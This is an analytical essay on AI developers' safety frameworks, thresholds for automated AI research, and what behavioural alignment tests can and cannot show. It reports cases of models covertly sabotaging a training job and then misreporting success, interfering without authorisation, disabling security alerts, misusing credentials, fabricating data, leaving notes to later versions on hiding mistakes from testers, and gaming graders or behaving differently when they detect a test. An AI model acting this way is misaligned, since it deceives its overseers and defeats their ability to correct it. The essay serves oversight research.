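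Still, 40% is not a high score. No company scored above 10% for measurable targets on misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals. None offered proof that its safeguards would meet its own loosely worded thresholds. Only OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, described how outsiders could verify their misuse safeguards, and both left this optional. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. Developers describe misuse in more detail than misalignment and have more safeguards against it, but an outsider would struggle to hold them to most of what they describe.

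The scores are based on what companies wrote, so a firm can score well while ignoring its promises, or badly because its document leaves out good practices. The researchers checked whether a framework includes a process, not whether the process is any good. They compared the frameworks with an earlier proposal that three of them had helped to write, and they disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3 might lose marks for turning a promise into a recommendation and gain some for spelling out what the argument should contain, and it is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

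Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that analysing the risks of frontier AI may require methods that people are still developing. For misalignment, this excuse explains some gaps better than others. Nobody knows what score on a test of values would justify trusting a model, so a developer that left the figure out may have had none it could honestly give. The excuse is weaker for omitting a minimum rate at which monitors must catch a hostile test agent. OpenAI described the test for that in 2025, but its framework did not set the rate.

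## Thresholds for AI systems that automate AI research

Several developers treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose frameworks cover it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which records a workshop the Georgetown University think tank ran in July 2025, applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and notes that some people see this as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The frameworks, however, address something closer to what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that this outcome is not inevitable.

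### How research bears on misalignment

In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic gives three reasons for concern about automated AI research. A country whose research suddenly sped up could gain a large lead in weapons and surveillance, even if its models did as they were told. Models with dangerous goals could do unbounded harm if they ran much of the research. And faster AI research would make many other AI risks arrive sooner. Anthropic's best guess is that, of the threats it considers, automated research is the most likely to transform the world, though its staff don't agree on a probability.

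Only the concern about dangerous goals requires a misaligned model, but research work greatly extends what such a model could do. A misaligned model that writes training code, selects training data and runs safety tests could tamper with its successors and with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic names this danger in its policy. The developer would then have the least reason to trust its evidence on alignment when that evidence mattered most. Even honest models would leave people less time to test each new model, because new models would arrive sooner.

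### Anthropic's changing threshold

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy. According to ETO's archive entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, or by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling", which is roughly the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it. In March 2025 Anthropic made these two separate levels, each with its own safeguards. Automating the entry-level researcher's work became the trigger for the affirmative case on misalignment.

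Version 3.0, in February 2026, moved the threshold from a model that could do an entry-level researcher's work to a "highly capable" model that could automate or greatly speed up a top team's research. Anthropic's working test was whether a model could deliver in one year the progress that would take two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024. This threshold is much higher, because a model might replace every junior researcher at a company without doubling the pace of progress.

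Readers noticed that the new wording could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which overall capabilities improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant overall capabilities. A model meets the revised threshold if it passes either of two tests. It passes the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It passes the second if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

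The clarification created a new difficulty, because nobody can observe how fast AI would be improving today if AI were not helping. Progress between 2018 and 2024 is on record, even if people measure it differently.

By July, in version 3.4, Anthropic had made the second test stricter. Progress must now be double the expected rate and also double the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If the expected rate were 10 points a year on some index and the fastest such rate were 14, progress would have to reach 28 points a year, where previously 20 would have been enough. Anthropic also changed the final condition, so that continuing the trend must now seem "likely to lead" to even greater acceleration, whereas before, the possibility was enough. There is a reasonable case for both changes, because a lucky run of human ideas shouldn't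 trigger the threshold, but they do make it harder to meet.

### Why doubling output need not double progress

Anthropic gives an example of what it means by twice the rate of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Twice the rate would fit two such years into one, so the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

To see why productivity is different, suppose AI doubles researchers' output, and they complete two years of work on algorithms in one. Algorithms then improve by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. The company has no more chips than it would have had anyway, so computing power still only triples:

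3 (computing power) × 9 (algorithms) = 27

At the old pace, a 27-fold gain would take a year and a half, because 9 to the power of 1.5 is 27. The researchers' output has doubled, but progress is only 1.5 times as fast. To reach an 81-fold gain without extra chips, they would have to triple their output.

Even this is generous, since AI may speed up only part of a researcher's work. A project might take five weeks of coding and five weeks of waiting for experiments to run. Doubling the coding speed cuts the project from 10 weeks to 7.5, so the team finishes a third more projects in a year. If algorithms then improve a third faster and everything else stays the same, a year brings about 14 months' worth of progress at the old pace.

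*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists expensive experiments as a possible bottleneck, along with diminishing returns to new ideas and the need to retrain models from scratch. It doesn't treat any of these as decisive, and suggests that full automation might still make software progress something like ten times faster. So the arithmetic is a reason not to equate productivity with progress, but it doesn't rule out a large acceleration.

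Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. In a survey it reported in February, 16 technical staff gave a median estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had raised productivity by 100%, with answers ranging from 30% to 700%. Yet the company estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year. The staff may have overestimated their gains.

### February to September 2026

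In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the old threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its tests were already becoming less useful for this. On one internal set of research tasks, scores were mostly near the maximum, so the test could barely register further improvement. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic could therefore no longer use that test to rule out equivalence, although the score didn't prove equivalence either, because the 0.6 line came from the test designer's judgment.

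Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff survey, in which it asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the surrounding software. The company reported that no participant thought the model met that threshold. Among other gaps, participants said that it could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and lacked the context needed to set priorities.

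The survey was weaker evidence than this suggests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who gave the model a 1% chance would have chosen the same answer as one who gave it 49%. Five of the 16 respondents at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them, and one never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them. It also found that the survey's title and wording might have biased respondents towards ruling the threshold out.

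METR's more important objection was to the question itself. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, that would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field, rather than on the evidence in the report. Anthropic planned to correct its account of the survey, and in May METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated the corrections.

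Claude Mythos Preview made the problem worse in April. *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card, reports that it beat the best human results on every task in Anthropic's automated research suite, so the suite was now saturated. On one task, it sped up a piece of code 399-fold, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace its researchers, particularly senior ones, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

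The pace of progress was also hard to determine. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's estimates on a capabilities index, which combines many test results into one score. Mythos Preview implied progress at between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier rate, depending on where the faster trend is taken to begin. Starting it at Opus 4.6 gives the highest figure, with growth rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, according to the post. A threshold of two falls inside that range, so the choice of starting point could decide whether it was met. Anthropic's conclusion didn't depend on that choice, because the company attributed the jump to advances by human researchers. An outsider would struggle to check this, as it depends on whether people or AI came up with the ideas inside the company.

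By August, Anthropic had a harder test called CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's second risk report. It gives a model problems that Anthropic has already solved in its own work, excluding those that Mythos Preview diagnoses reliably, and measures how often the model finds the root cause. An internal system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would mean a model could fully replace its research staff, so the test has some room before it saturates. But the 85% mark is again a judgment about how a test score relates to the ability to do a job, and diagnosing problems is only part of research.

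Mowshowitz also writes that a substantial number of engineers had begun to say that AI could replace junior employees within several months. This would have been a strong sign that the affirmative case was about to become mandatory under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, but not under the current version, whose threshold concerns the whole research staff or the overall pace of progress.

In the August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A Benzinga article carried by Webull says the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Axios reports that Anthropic also saw signs of acceleration in models' ability to do research by themselves. Anthropic rated the risk "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says this rating was unchanged but that Anthropic held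 it with less conviction, although the February report that METR reviewed had rated the risk "very low".

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, again reported no sustained twofold acceleration. In the same month, an Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development reported the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. It is useful evidence of how much work people are delegating, but a company could delegate a quarter of its research and see little change in the pace, especially if the delegated part was never the bottleneck. Anthropic also notes that it used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads.

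### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its thresholds for self-improvement on both researcher productivity and the pace of AI progress. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect, compared with a 2024 baseline, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This is close to the reading that Anthropic rejected in version 3.1. The Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

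Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also separates the two ideas. One level covers models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another covers models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The three companies could therefore reach different answers from the same facts. If automation tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic's threshold would probably be met, OpenAI's fivefold test would not, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether threefold was "substantially" faster.

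In September 2026, OpenAI made the narrower claim that it had an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* describes a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This resembles Anthropic's old entry-level researcher threshold, but a real junior researcher also has to deal with badly defined tasks. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements, and completing such tasks does not show how much faster AI is progressing.

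Researchers disagree about how much more of AI research models can automate. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* quotes the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who expects models to take over junior research work but to lack the taste and creativity needed to set a long-term agenda. If he is right, companies' models could pass thresholds based on the work of junior staff long before those based on the work of whole teams.

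### A difficulty of measurement

These thresholds are hard to judge, but for different reasons than alignment is. If AI doubled the pace of progress for a year, the resulting models would be much more capable than they would otherwise have been. Outsiders could see much of the gain in released models, and auditors with access could test the rest. A model with a hidden goal, however, might behave no differently from one without it until it acted on that goal.

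Some of the problems also have ordinary remedies. Developers can write harder tests when the old ones saturate, though they may have to keep doing so. For surveys, METR recommends more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggests tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on different research inputs, which might reveal an acceleration earlier. Attributing progress to AI is harder. A company could compare teams that use its best models with teams that don't, but that would measure productivity, and the company would still have to estimate how the extra output affected overall progress.

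The two problems overlap somewhat, since a misaligned model could deliberately do badly on a research test. Hiding a real acceleration would be harder, because the model would have to hold back on everyday work for months while its developer was trying to get better work from it.

Waiting for clear proof of a doubling is risky. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic regards a doubling as a possible early warning of much faster progress, in which effective scaling reaches between a thousandfold and ten billionfold within a year. A measure that only registers a doubling after several model generations might give that warning too late. The size of the acceleration is also hard to predict, according to a statement published by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and signed by senior figures at several leading companies. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington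 think tank IFP, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but much less understanding of how far this would accelerate capabilities.

Developers could still agree on an index, a baseline and a multiple, and let someone else check the result. The requirement that AI caused the acceleration would leave some room for judgment, and a company nearing the threshold could also change it. Mowshowitz expects companies to do this if a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless. He would rather they honoured such thresholds even when they think the crossing shouldn't count.

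## What tests of a model's behaviour can and cannot show

Most public evidence on misalignment comes from behavioural tests, in which evaluators put a model in a staged situation and record what it does. When the tests find no misalignment, the strength of that evidence depends on how many situations the evaluators tried, how likely the tests were to find a fault if there was one, and whether the model behaved as it would have outside the test.

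### From scenario to score

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) explain in detail how they build and score such tests. They start by guessing where an AI agent could do harm, then turn the guess into a simulated workplace. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project. The project is about to train a model in a way that removes the model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini reads in simulated Slack messages that it objected to this earlier, and that the project lead overruled it and restricted its right to post. The training job is due to start that night, and Gemini can edit the files the job uses.

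Petri, an auditing tool run by an AI model, then plays out the scenario with the model under test. In the transcript the researchers chose as their main example, Gemini replaced some of the job's data with zeros so that the job would finish normally without removing anything. Gemini reported success and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

To estimate how often this happens, the researchers ran the same scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, classified each transcript, for example as covert sabotage or compliance. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the job in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once, and the other ten models never did. But many of those ten openly blocked or changed the job without permission, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate is therefore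 0% if only covert sabotage counts, and 65% if any unauthorised interference does.

The AI judge can also get the answer wrong, and its error rate can depend on what it is told its answers will be used for. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an operator's instruction, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 16.7%. A stricter definition of compliance cut the error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, but Mythos Preview then returned no usable label in most calls, usually because it refused to give one.

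The refusals in those transcripts concerned AI welfare and mass surveillance, which the researchers picked because Claude models often treat them as morally important. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary grading, but they are still a reason for evaluators to check their judges, especially when the judge and the model under test come from the same developer. Test settings can also affect the results. Claude Opus 4.8's measured error rate rose from 50.0% to 74.4% when the researchers gave it more room to reason, because the earlier limit had cut off some of its answers.

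People reading transcripts can make the opposite mistake. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered chances to cheat. The automated graders marked some runs as cheating, and peralice at first assumed that the graders had bugs, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

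### OpenAI's three approaches

In its post of 3 December 2026, OpenAI says it measures alignment through fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial auditing by AI agents.

OpenAI usually builds its fixed tests by turning a known failure into a set of tasks with defined criteria, which it then runs on successive models. The tests for GPT-6.2 check, among other things, whether agents get around an explicit refusal of permission, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Since the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can compare models and notice when an old problem returns. But the tests are poor at finding problems that nobody has seen yet. They can also become less reliable over time, because a newer model may spot inconsistencies in an environment that seemed realistic to its predecessor.

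Observation covers a much wider range of situations. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change the training. Another reason to test at this stage, given in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), is that some concerning behaviour may be hard to see in the finished model.

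OpenAI also monitors how its models behave in real work, including work within the company. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. An evaluator would be unlikely to think of that scenario in advance. But the agent had already disabled the alerts by the time anyone could learn from the case.

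Before releasing a model, OpenAI estimates how often it will fail by simulating deployment. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes the method, in which the new model continues real conversations from a recent model, with identifying details removed, from a fixed starting point. OpenAI also tested the method on WildChat, an older public collection of conversations, and compared the predicted failure rates with those it later saw in production. For 95% of the predictions, the predicted and actual rates were within a factor of about 11 of each other. If the simulation predicted a failure in one conversation in 10,000, the true rate would typically lie between one in 110,000 and one in 900. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to confirm that a model meets a strict limit. When OpenAI used its own deployment data instead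 of WildChat, the errors were smaller by a factor of 1.86.

The remaining approach, adversarial auditing, gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. Besides the fabricated data and misused credentials that OpenAI has reported, the auditors found models trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, according to Infobae. HeadTopics notes that auditing alone cannot show how often such behaviour occurs in real use. If an auditor tries 10,000 variations of a task and one leads to sabotage, the developer knows that sabotage is possible, but ordinary users may run into the same conditions far more or far less often than once in 10,000 tasks.

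OpenAI argues that the three approaches together give stronger evidence than any one alone. This seems right where their weaknesses differ. An auditor can find a failure that the fixed tests don't cover, and monitoring can then show whether it happens in practice. The three approaches help less against a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises, since that opportunity may not appear in the results of any of them.

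### How much a clean record proves

The rule of thumb of three divided by the number of trials comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run of a test, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

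The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty such sets of runs would show no instances of the behaviour, which is what "below 3/n with 95% confidence" means.

Ten models never secretly sabotaged the training job in 20 runs each. For each of them, the upper bound on the rate of covert sabotage in that exact scenario is about 15%. A model that secretly sabotaged the job in one run out of ten, on average, would still show no sabotage in 20 runs about 12% of the time. Lynch and colleagues therefore say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs in a model but are too few to rank models by rate.

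To bring the bound down to one in a million, evaluators would need three million runs without a failure. If each run took ten minutes, they would take 500,000 hours in total, or about three weeks with 1,000 copies of the model running in parallel. A large developer could probably manage that, but scoring the results would be harder. A judge that wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000 would leave people with 3,000 to check, and a judge that missed real failures would make the model seem safer than it is. A single confirmed failure would raise the number of runs needed to about 4.7 million. Aviation engineers have the same problem with software that must be more reliable than any feasible test could show.

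The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they wouldn't be. The three million runs might consist of 300 scenarios, each repeated 10,000 times. If the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the evaluators have sampled only 300 situations. If no run showed the fault, the upper bound on the share of situations that bring it out would then be 3/300, or 1%. That is 10,000 times higher than the bound they wanted, and repeating the same scenarios more times would hardly lower it.

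A model's conduct seems to depend heavily on the scenario. DeepSeek V4 never secretly sabotaged the training job in its 20 runs. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, where a company founder wanted to hide a payment to himself, it tampered with the records in all 20 runs. These are different kinds of misconduct, so combining them into a 50% failure rate would make little sense.

Comparisons between models can also change with the scenarios. The security company Gray Swan runs a public tracker that measures how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates over 25 scenarios, with GPT-6.2 Astra lowest at 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%. The 0.8% must come from repeated runs, because one failure in 25 single runs would be 4%. The two Claude models tied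 on this tracker, but on peralice's benchmark, which also measures cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

A larger and more varied set of scenarios would help, but it still wouldn't be a random sample of the situations the model will meet after release. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to the models they were working with, so their rates probably overstate how often those models misbehave in ordinary use. For other models, a low rate may only mean that the researchers didn't find the right version of the scenario. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also points out that many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so evaluators have no real cases to sample.

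There are real cases of more ordinary misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. Severe misrepresentation of success and evasion of monitoring each happened in about 2% of sessions, or roughly 170. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the tests were converted. Such figures are a better guide to everyday reliability than staged tests, at least for the kinds of users in the sample. But 8,600 sessions are far too few to reveal a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions.

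### From a clean result to a probability

A bound on a model's failure rate doesn't give the probability that the model is misaligned. To calculate that probability after a clean result, evaluators need Bayes' rule and two more numbers: the prior, which is how likely misalignment seemed before the test, and the detection rate, which is the chance that the assessment finds misalignment in a misaligned model. The figures below are illustrative.

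Imagine 1,000 models, of which 50 are misaligned, so the prior is 5%. Assume that the assessment never raises a false alarm, which means that the 950 others all pass. With a detection rate of 50%, the assessment catches 25 of the misaligned models and passes the other 25. Of the 975 models with a clean result, 25 are misaligned, or about 2.6%. With a detection rate of 95%, only 2.5 misaligned models would pass on average, and the share falls to about 0.26%. In general, for a detection rate d:

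P(misaligned, given a clean result) = prior × (1 − d) / [prior × (1 − d) + (1 − prior)]

| Detection rate | Remaining probability from a 5% prior | Remaining probability from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.26% | 1.2% |

The same clean report could therefore cut the probability to a half or a nineteenth of what it was. A company can't make up for an unknown detection rate by listing more tests, because the effect of extra tests depends on whether they miss the same models. If a second test also had a detection rate of 50% and missed models independently of the first, two clean results would lower the probability from 5% to about 1.3%. If both tests missed exactly the same models, it would stay at 2.6%.

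Nobody knows how often tests would detect a real hidden goal in a frontier model. Researchers try to estimate this rate by planting flaws in models and seeing whether auditors find them. The rate depends on the kind of misalignment. A set of tests might catch nearly every model that cheats at coding but almost no misaligned models that can tell when they are being tested.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument for the extreme case. Suppose all the tests share a feature, such as the structure of their prompts, that is less common outside tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects that feature will then give the same answers as a model that always behaves well, and no finite number of such tests can tell them apart. In the earlier example, the detection rate would be zero, so a 5% prior would stay at 5%.

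The second model might have a different goal that it pursues outside the tests, or it might just be overfitted to their quirks, so it need not be scheming. The argument covers both cases because the two look the same in the test. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that such models are common. It also covers only evidence from behaviour under test, so evidence from a model's internal workings or from real use could still distinguish the two.

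### When a model recognises the test

This argument matters in practice because models can increasingly tell tests from real use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward. OpenAI saw similar reasoning increase while training o3 and later models, even though that training was aimed at capabilities. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario.

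A model's awareness of being tested is difficult to measure. The UK AISI case study distinguishes unprompted awareness, where a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or its answers, from prompted awareness, where evaluators ask it to tell test transcripts from real ones. Counting unprompted mentions may underestimate awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Success when prompted shows that a model can tell the transcripts apart, but not that it recognised a given test while taking it.

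In 2025, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research to train o3 and o4-mini to read a specification that ruled out scheming and reason about it before acting. According to Techopedia's *OpenAI Battles AI Scheming, but Experts See Gaps*, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But Apollo's Hobbhahn reports that covert behaviour increases when researchers remove a model's awareness of the test and decreases when they add it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test more often, and we can't tell how much from these percentages.

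Newer system cards measure evaluation awareness in more depth. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits with tools for reading the model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape its behaviour. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links this recognition to a concrete choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

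cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. A simple formula shows why that matters. If a is the share of runs in which a model thinks it is being tested, then:

observed failure rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model suspects a test in 60% of test runs and 10% of real tasks. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 4.6%, while the rate in real tasks is 9.1%. If it instead misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects a test and 1% of the time otherwise, they will measure 6.4%, while the real rate is only 1.9%. Knowing that the model suspects a test in 60% of test runs doesn't help evaluators correct the result unless they also know how its misbehaviour rate changes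 when it suspects a test.

Models may behave better when they know someone is checking. In peralice's experiment, adding one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used a single environment, where the opportunity to cheat was obvious.

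OpenAI's larger comparison found a difference in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how six models respond to a warning or restriction during a long task. It compares a safety test called "respect warnings" with similar moments in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

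A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. A plausible explanation is that a model looking for planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it. When Hsu and Arnesen tested the effect directly, telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised its success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

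The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. Awareness may not explain the whole gap, since the staged warnings could have differed from real ones in other ways. Still, OpenAI reports that models that scored better on the test tended to do better in production, so the test may have ranked the models usefully even though its estimates of their failure rates were wrong.

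Anthropic deliberately produced a more extreme example. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it did no worse than ordinary Opus, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do the things it had refused. A test with visible grading would therefore exaggerate the danger this model poses in ordinary conversation, while a test without any sign of grading would miss the danger in graded work.

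According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unusable.

Developers' main response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also accepts that its models may notice tests more often than its measurements indicate. Even if the files look convincing, a model offered a chance to sabotage a critical system may suspect a test because the situation is so unusual. Researchers can weaken a model's awareness of being tested by intervening on its internal activity, then observe how it behaves. They can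 also compare a model's behaviour in tests and in production, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but only for situations that occur in production.

### What tests have found and missed

Despite these problems, tests do reveal unwanted behaviour. In the simulation about the hidden payment, the founder, who was closing his company, asked GPT-5.5 to tidy the records. In one run, it removed the entry showing a $35,000 transfer to him but refused to falsify the board minutes. In another, it sent investors the misleading figure, then used the founder's laptop to warn them against it after he had told it to stop. A developer can learn from these runs that the model sometimes helps to conceal fraud and sometimes acts against it on its own initiative. OpenAI's specification calls for it to refuse instead of doing either.

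Developers also find failures while training and testing their models on ordinary tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* covers six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. One model, without permission, used an exposed access key to look for a county's earnings figures, and made them up when it couldn't find them. Another had to cite a web page for its answer, so it uploaded the answer to the internet and cited that. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions for later versions of itself on how to hide mistakes from testers.

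These results show that behavioural tests are useful. Developers found real faults, some involving concealment, and could act on them. The Bayes example shows that even an assessment that misses half of all misaligned models is worth running. A finding of misbehaviour also doesn't depend on the assumptions that weaken a clean result. If a model hides sabotage in a realistic setting, it has that tendency in at least some circumstances, whether or not the scenario was typical.

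Even when a test finds misbehaviour, the result is a little harder to interpret if the model may have suspected it was being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the training job more often than any other model, and it also wrote most often that it might be in a test, in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged the job secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Lynch and colleagues could not rule out that Gemini treated the whole scenario as a test. Their main example is a run in which it mentioned no such suspicion, which makes that explanation less likely there, but they accept that a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

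Reassuring conclusions need more caution. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to developers who call a model better aligned because it scored better on simulations of everyday tasks, and asks them to write "better on the evals" if that is what they mean. The objection is fair for claims about hidden goals, but less persuasive for the behaviour that the tests sample, because OpenAI's test scores and simulations did predict something about real use.

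Developers cannot work out what share of a model's faults their tests detect by counting the faults they find. If they find ten, the model may have ten or a hundred, and they learn about the ones they missed only if something else exposes them. This has happened at least once. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before deploying it inside the company, but found the most concerning behaviour only later, during internal use.

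## Checking the tests with deliberately misaligned models

A developer can measure how often its assessment misses flaws by testing it on models that were given flaws on purpose. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. Researchers call these deliberately misaligned models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed to study disease. With enough such models, the share of flaws that the second team finds is an estimate of the detection rate, which was missing from the Bayes calculation in the previous section.

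With only a few models, the estimate is very rough. Suppose the investigators find the flaw in three of four models. Their best estimate is 75%, but very different rates could have produced the same result. If the true detection rate is d and the searches are independent, then:

P(finding at least three) = 4d³(1 − d) + d⁴

P(finding at most three) = 1 − d⁴

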